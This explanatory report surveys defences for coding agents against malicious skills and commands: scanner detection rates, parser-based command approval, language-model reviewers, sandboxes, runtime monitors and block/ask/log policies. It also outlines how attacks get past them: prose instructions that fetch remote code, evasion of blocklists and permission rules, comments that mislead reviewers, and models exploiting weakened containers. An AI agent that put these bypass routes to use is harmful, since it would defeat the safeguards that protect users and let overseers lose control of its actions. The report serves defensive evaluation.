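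Harmful instructions may also be written in prose. Many coding agents can load skills, which are folders of written instructions for a particular kind of task, often with helper scripts. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a published skill whose scripts folder was empty but whose instructions told the agent to run code from elsewhere. A script classifier would have nothing to scan until the agent fetched that code.

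### What the scanners in AgentTrap examined

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a test from skills of this kind, with 91 tasks that include a malicious skill and 50 that include a harmless one. The user always asks for something ordinary, such as an edited slide deck, and the malicious skills include the harmful step in their normal routine. Ten of the malicious skills come from ClawHub, a public library of skills. The researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful steps to popular harmless skills.

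Before running any agents, they tried six scanners on the skills.

| Scanner | What it does | Malicious skills flagged, of 91 | Harmless skills flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | runs antivirus engines on one zip archive per skill | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, rules only | applies a static analyser and signature-like rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, rules only | searches instructions and helper scripts for text patterns | 31 | 7 |
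| MalBench with a language model | adds a language model to the text patterns | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan | combines text patterns with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own reviewer | has a language model read the skill files | 80 | 2 |

SkillScan caught 50 out of 91, the most of any scanner that the researchers hadn't designed themselves. It uses a language model as well as rules, so its result doesn't show the limit of rule-based scanning. The scanners that used only rules caught at most 31. None of the six scanners is a trained syntax-tree classifier, so the table gives no detection rate for SCORE. The results also combine tasks whose harm is in prose with tasks whose harm is in code, and a script classifier could have detected only the harm in code.

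VirusTotal's zero is limited evidence against antivirus engines. Most of the malicious skills were new, so no antivirus company could have had fingerprints of those. For safety, the researchers had also replaced dangerous destinations with inert ones, which removed any known addresses that a signature could match. They uploaded whole archives, so the result doesn't show how the engines would have judged each script separately. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the zero to attacks that work through instructions and behaviour, which signatures don't describe.

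The 80 for the researchers' own reviewer may be too favourable, because they based its prompt partly on expert analysis of plausible attacks on skills, and similar analysis guided the attacks they built. Two false alarms in 50 are compatible with an underlying false positive rate (FPR) anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

The agents were not a reliable check on the skills either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code blocked or refused 56 of the 91 attacks, and 33 succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex blocked 2, and 64 succeeded. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better. Attacks that changed system files or configuration were among the most successful because they looked like ordinary setup work. A static classifier would have the same difficulty.

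### Rules for insecure code

Meta's CodeShield checks code from a language model for known weaknesses before anyone uses it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes it as covering seven programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. A fast scan handles about 90% of the code, and a slower one handles the rest.

CodeShield's precision is 96% and its true positive rate (TPR) is 79%. Both figures come from *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), where researchers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand. The prompts were meant to test for insecure coding habits, so the samples probably contained more weaknesses than everyday code, on which precision would be lower. The TPR can also be much lower for some weaknesses. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that, in code from a model whose training data an attacker had tampered with, CodeShield missed three types of vulnerable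 code entirely and caught 75% of a fourth.

None of these figures is about malware, so CodeShield could run alongside a malware classifier but wouldn't make up for malware the classifier misses.

### Command approval with a parser

Several coding tools already parse an agent's shell commands, in some cases with tree-sitter, the parser that SCORE-T uses. They use the tree to find the separate commands in a line and compare each one with a list of what the user allows, but not to estimate whether a command is malicious.

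Suppose the user has allowed `git add`, and the agent wants to run this outside the sandbox:

```
git add . && rm notes.txt
```

OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits the line in two and checks both halves, so the permission for `git add` doesn't cover the deletion. If the rules conflict, the strictest one applies. Codex splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If a line contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole line as one call to the shell, and a rule for `git add` doesn't match it.

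Claude Code similarly requires permission for every part of a combined command. According to Anthropic's documentation, its rules for refusing a command also apply to commands nested inside others. The code editor Zed also checks each part of a chained command. OpenCode, another coding agent, parses every shell command with tree-sitter to keep permissions narrow. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that a user who chooses to always allow a `git commit` permits other commits but not all Git commands. The study found no risk classifier or list of dangerous commands in OpenCode.

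Vendors acknowledge the limits of this method. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic command approval in the editor VS Code a convenience, "not a security boundary". VS Code parses commands for other shells with the Bash grammar, which can miss differences in syntax, and obfuscated commands can bypass its rules. Anthropic similarly warns that a Claude Code rule against `git push`, for example, doesn't match a push with an extra option before the word `push`.

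Lists of forbidden commands seem especially weak. Rashidi reports on a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which a language model proposed ways around each list and the researchers tested these bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass.

Command approval also gives little information about scripts, because a rule that allows `python` applies whatever the script contains. A malware classifier that reads the file would therefore add something. It would add much less for a one-line command, most of which the parser and the user's list already cover.

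### Review by a language model

A language model can read a script along with the instructions around it and explain its verdict. In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) trained one to do this for scripts, starting with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly downloadable model, and 900 scripts whose labels they had checked with detection rules, sandbox runs and experts. The model then labelled 157,126 more scripts from VirusTotal. The researchers kept the 101,277 on which its answers were consistent and confident, and trained a second version on these as well.

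On 3,636 test scripts in five languages, the original model labelled 83.1% correctly and the final version 91.5%. Most of the improvement came from Windows batch files, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 82.4%. The test did not include Perl. The final version's accuracy was 96.3% for Bash and 92.6% for Python.

These accuracies are lower than SCORE's, but the test was probably harder. All the scripts, including the benign ones, came from VirusTotal, and SCORE also raised far more false alarms on VirusTotal scripts. The final version of AutoMalDesc made about 309 errors. Apostu and colleagues give no FPR, but if only a tenth of those errors were false alarms, the FPR would be 1.7%, ten times SCORE's published rate. False alarms probably made up more than a tenth of the errors, since the first version raised at least 110 on the same scripts.

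The explanations need checking too. Human judges found invented details in 14 of the final version's summaries of about 215 short scripts. They also noticed that the summaries sometimes overstated the danger of harmless scripts. Long scripts didn't fit into the model's input, which is also a problem with SCORE.

Language-model review costs more than a small classifier, so some systems use it only on files that a cheaper check flags as suspicious. SkillSieve does this in three stages. The first stage searches a skill for about 60 text patterns, counts suspicious operations in the syntax trees of its scripts, and checks details such as whether its name imitates a popular skill. Suspicious skills go to a language model, which answers four separate questions, such as whether the scripts match the written instructions. Skills that still look risky go to a jury of three other models. If their votes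 differ, SkillSieve shows each model the others' reasons and has them vote again.

Hou and Yang tested SkillSieve on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills.

| Stages used | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| First stage and four questions | 100% | 8.4% | 66.3% |
| All three stages | 94.5% | 1.5% | 91.2% |

The first stage caught every malicious skill partly because Hou and Yang chose its threshold on these same skills. The lowest score of any malicious skill was 0.35, and they set the threshold at 0.3. On new skills, some malware would probably score below 0.3, so the later stages would never receive it.

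On the whole ClawHub archive of 49,592 skills, the first stage passed 14% on to the language models, at an average of about $0.04 each. The average cost per skill is therefore:

```
0.14 · $0.04 = $0.0056
```

Hou and Yang round this to $0.006 and estimate about $297 for the whole archive. Sending every skill to one language model would cost about $496. Most skills never reach a language model, but the saving is only 40% because each suspicious skill requires several calls.

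Hou and Yang also tried a learned model, XGBoost, in place of the first stage's handwritten scoring. Its F1 score was 0.918 on held-out skills, but fell to 0.671 when none of the test skills came from authors in the training data. It also missed malicious skills at every threshold they tried, so they don't let it clear any skill as safe. In an optional version of SkillSieve, XGBoost can only declare a skill malicious, and only when its confidence is very high. This reduces the language models' work by about a third but adds two false alarms. SCORE is a different kind of model, but Erdemir and colleagues haven't published a test on new authors, so it could have the same weakness.

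Language-model reviewers have their own weakness. The security company ESET reported in September 2026 that text in a script's comments can disrupt them (WeLiveSecurity, *GuardBreaker*).

### Sandboxes and runtime monitors

A sandbox limits what any code can do, so it doesn't depend on recognising malicious code, and obfuscating a command doesn't change the limits. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, Claude Code checks its permission rules before a command runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox while the command and any programs it starts are running.

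The sandbox still allows any harm that needs only the files and networks inside it. It also may not cover everything the agent does. Microsoft notes that VS Code's sandbox applies to terminal commands but not to every tool. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes can also have faults. Rashidi describes a test in which capable models found and exploited the weaknesses in deliberately weakened containers, a common type of sandbox.

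Runtime monitors watch what code does, and some can connect several actions. Agent-Sentry, a monitor in Rashidi's survey, compares an agent's actions with those from earlier legitimate runs. It stopped 94.3% of prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded in two test collections, and let 95.1% of harmless runs finish. The Cork experiment, where seven versions of a script left the same traces, also supports using a monitor, though nobody had adapted those versions to the monitor.

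*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a sandbox run adds to static evidence by giving the same language-model reviewer different information about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Information given to the reviewer | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 54 | 21 |
| Skill files and static rule matches | 28 | 3 |
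| Skill files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

Adding the static matches alone removed most of the false alarms but also almost halved the number of detections, possibly because the reviewer took a lack of serious matches as a sign of safety. If so, a "benign" verdict from a malware classifier could mislead a reviewer in the same way, though this experiment used general malware rules rather than such a classifier.

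The sandbox record helped more, but some of the improvement may have come from a second language model's judgement rather than from the behaviour it recorded. That model, Claude Opus 4.8, operated the sandbox with instructions to skip anything dangerous and note what it had skipped. Each skill also ran only once, so harm that needs a particular date, password or user request might not have appeared.

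Truong-Le and colleagues tested ready-made scanners on the same skills. Without its language model, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With a small language model added, it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. In AgentTrap, Cisco's rules had caught only 26 of 91 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 50 harmless ones. The two tests used different skills and set-ups, and the gap between their results suggests that a scanner's published rates may not hold elsewhere.

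Published times also vary widely, as the next table shows. The tests used different hardware and input sizes, so only the large differences mean much.

| Check | Input | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE, sequential model | one script | 45 ms on average |
| CodeShield | code from a language model | under 70 ms for most scans, over 300 ms for a tenth |
| SkillSieve, first stage | one skill | 38 ms on average |
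| SkillSieve, four questions | one skill | typically 2 to 5 seconds |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, all evidence | one skill and its sandbox record | up to 5 minutes in the sandbox, then a median of 109 seconds for the review |

A wait of several minutes may be acceptable before installing a skill that an agent will use for months, but it would not be acceptable before each command the agent runs.

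### One paper in 39

Research offers little help in choosing between these checks. Rashidi's July 2026 survey covers 39 papers on the security of what agents execute. Six are about access control and five are about isolation, but none of the eleven compares its method with one of the other kind on the same test.

Only one of the 39 papers is about static analysis of agent-written code, and it isn't about malware. In it, coding agents attempted 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities from 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model produced code that both worked and was secure in 23.8% of cases.

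The count probably understates the work on scanning. Rashidi searched for terms such as "sandbox", "coding agent" and "access control", which a paper about malware detection might not contain, and counted each paper in only one category. But the result is consistent with the lack of any published test of a syntax-tree classifier on agent-written scripts.

### Block, ask or log

When a check flags something, the screen can block it, ask a person, or let it run and keep a record. Hou and Yang argue for blocking in doubtful cases because a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm. If most of SkillSieve's jury, but not all of it, votes "safe" in the second vote, the system treats the skill as malicious until a person has reviewed it. This happened with 4 of the 390 test skills, one of which was malicious and would have passed a simple majority vote.

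That policy causes little disruption for skills, which can usually wait. An agent in the middle of a task can't continue without its command, so blocking a harmless command delays the work. The agent may also try another way to do what was blocked, so blocking a harmful command may not prevent the harm. OpenAI's documentation advises people who forbid a command to name an alternative in the rule. Asking for approval amounts to blocking if nobody is there to answer. OpenCode, for instance, rejects every approval request when it runs unattended.

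Asking the user can help because they often know things the code can't show, such as whether the reports were meant to go. But users approve almost every request for a single action, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By contrast, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they pay attention to some questions.

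Some tools put a language model between the check and the user. With VS Code's "assisted permissions", a model assesses each action, and VS Code asks the user only about those the model doesn't approve. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model analyses any shell command outside the allowed list before the user decides, so that users don't blindly approve obfuscated commands. This makes the prompt more informative, but the decision then depends on a model that can be wrong.

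Logging doesn't interrupt anyone, and it suits actions that someone can undo. Rashidi describes a file system that stages an agent's changes separately and keeps snapshots, so the user can correct mistakes afterwards. Snapshots can't undo the leak of a password. Even so, if a check wrongly allows an action, the log may be the only way to discover the mistake.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) argues for asking for approval when a parser can't read a command. Under its rule, a command may run without approval only if the software interprets every character exactly as the shell will. It recommends a strict reading for approving commands and a looser one for refusing them, so that uncertainty never makes a command more likely to run. The rule leads to more prompts for odd but harmless commands, and the paper's own software doesn't yet meet it. Claude Code similarly asks for approval if it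 can't fully parse a command that would otherwise run automatically as read-only, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

Blocking everything that can't be parsed would be harsher. SkillSieve's first stage recorded 1,623 skills in the ClawHub archive as unparseable, about one in thirty. Hou and Yang still search such files for text patterns and don't treat a parsing failure as proof of malice.

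Obfuscated code that does parse is harder to judge, since plenty of it is harmless. SkillSieve treats obfuscation as a reason to look more closely. In Hou and Yang's tests, encoded attacks scored 0.35 in the first stage, just enough to reach the language model. For high-risk work, Microsoft advises running the agent's commands in a sandbox or container, which limits what the code can do whether or not anyone has understood it.
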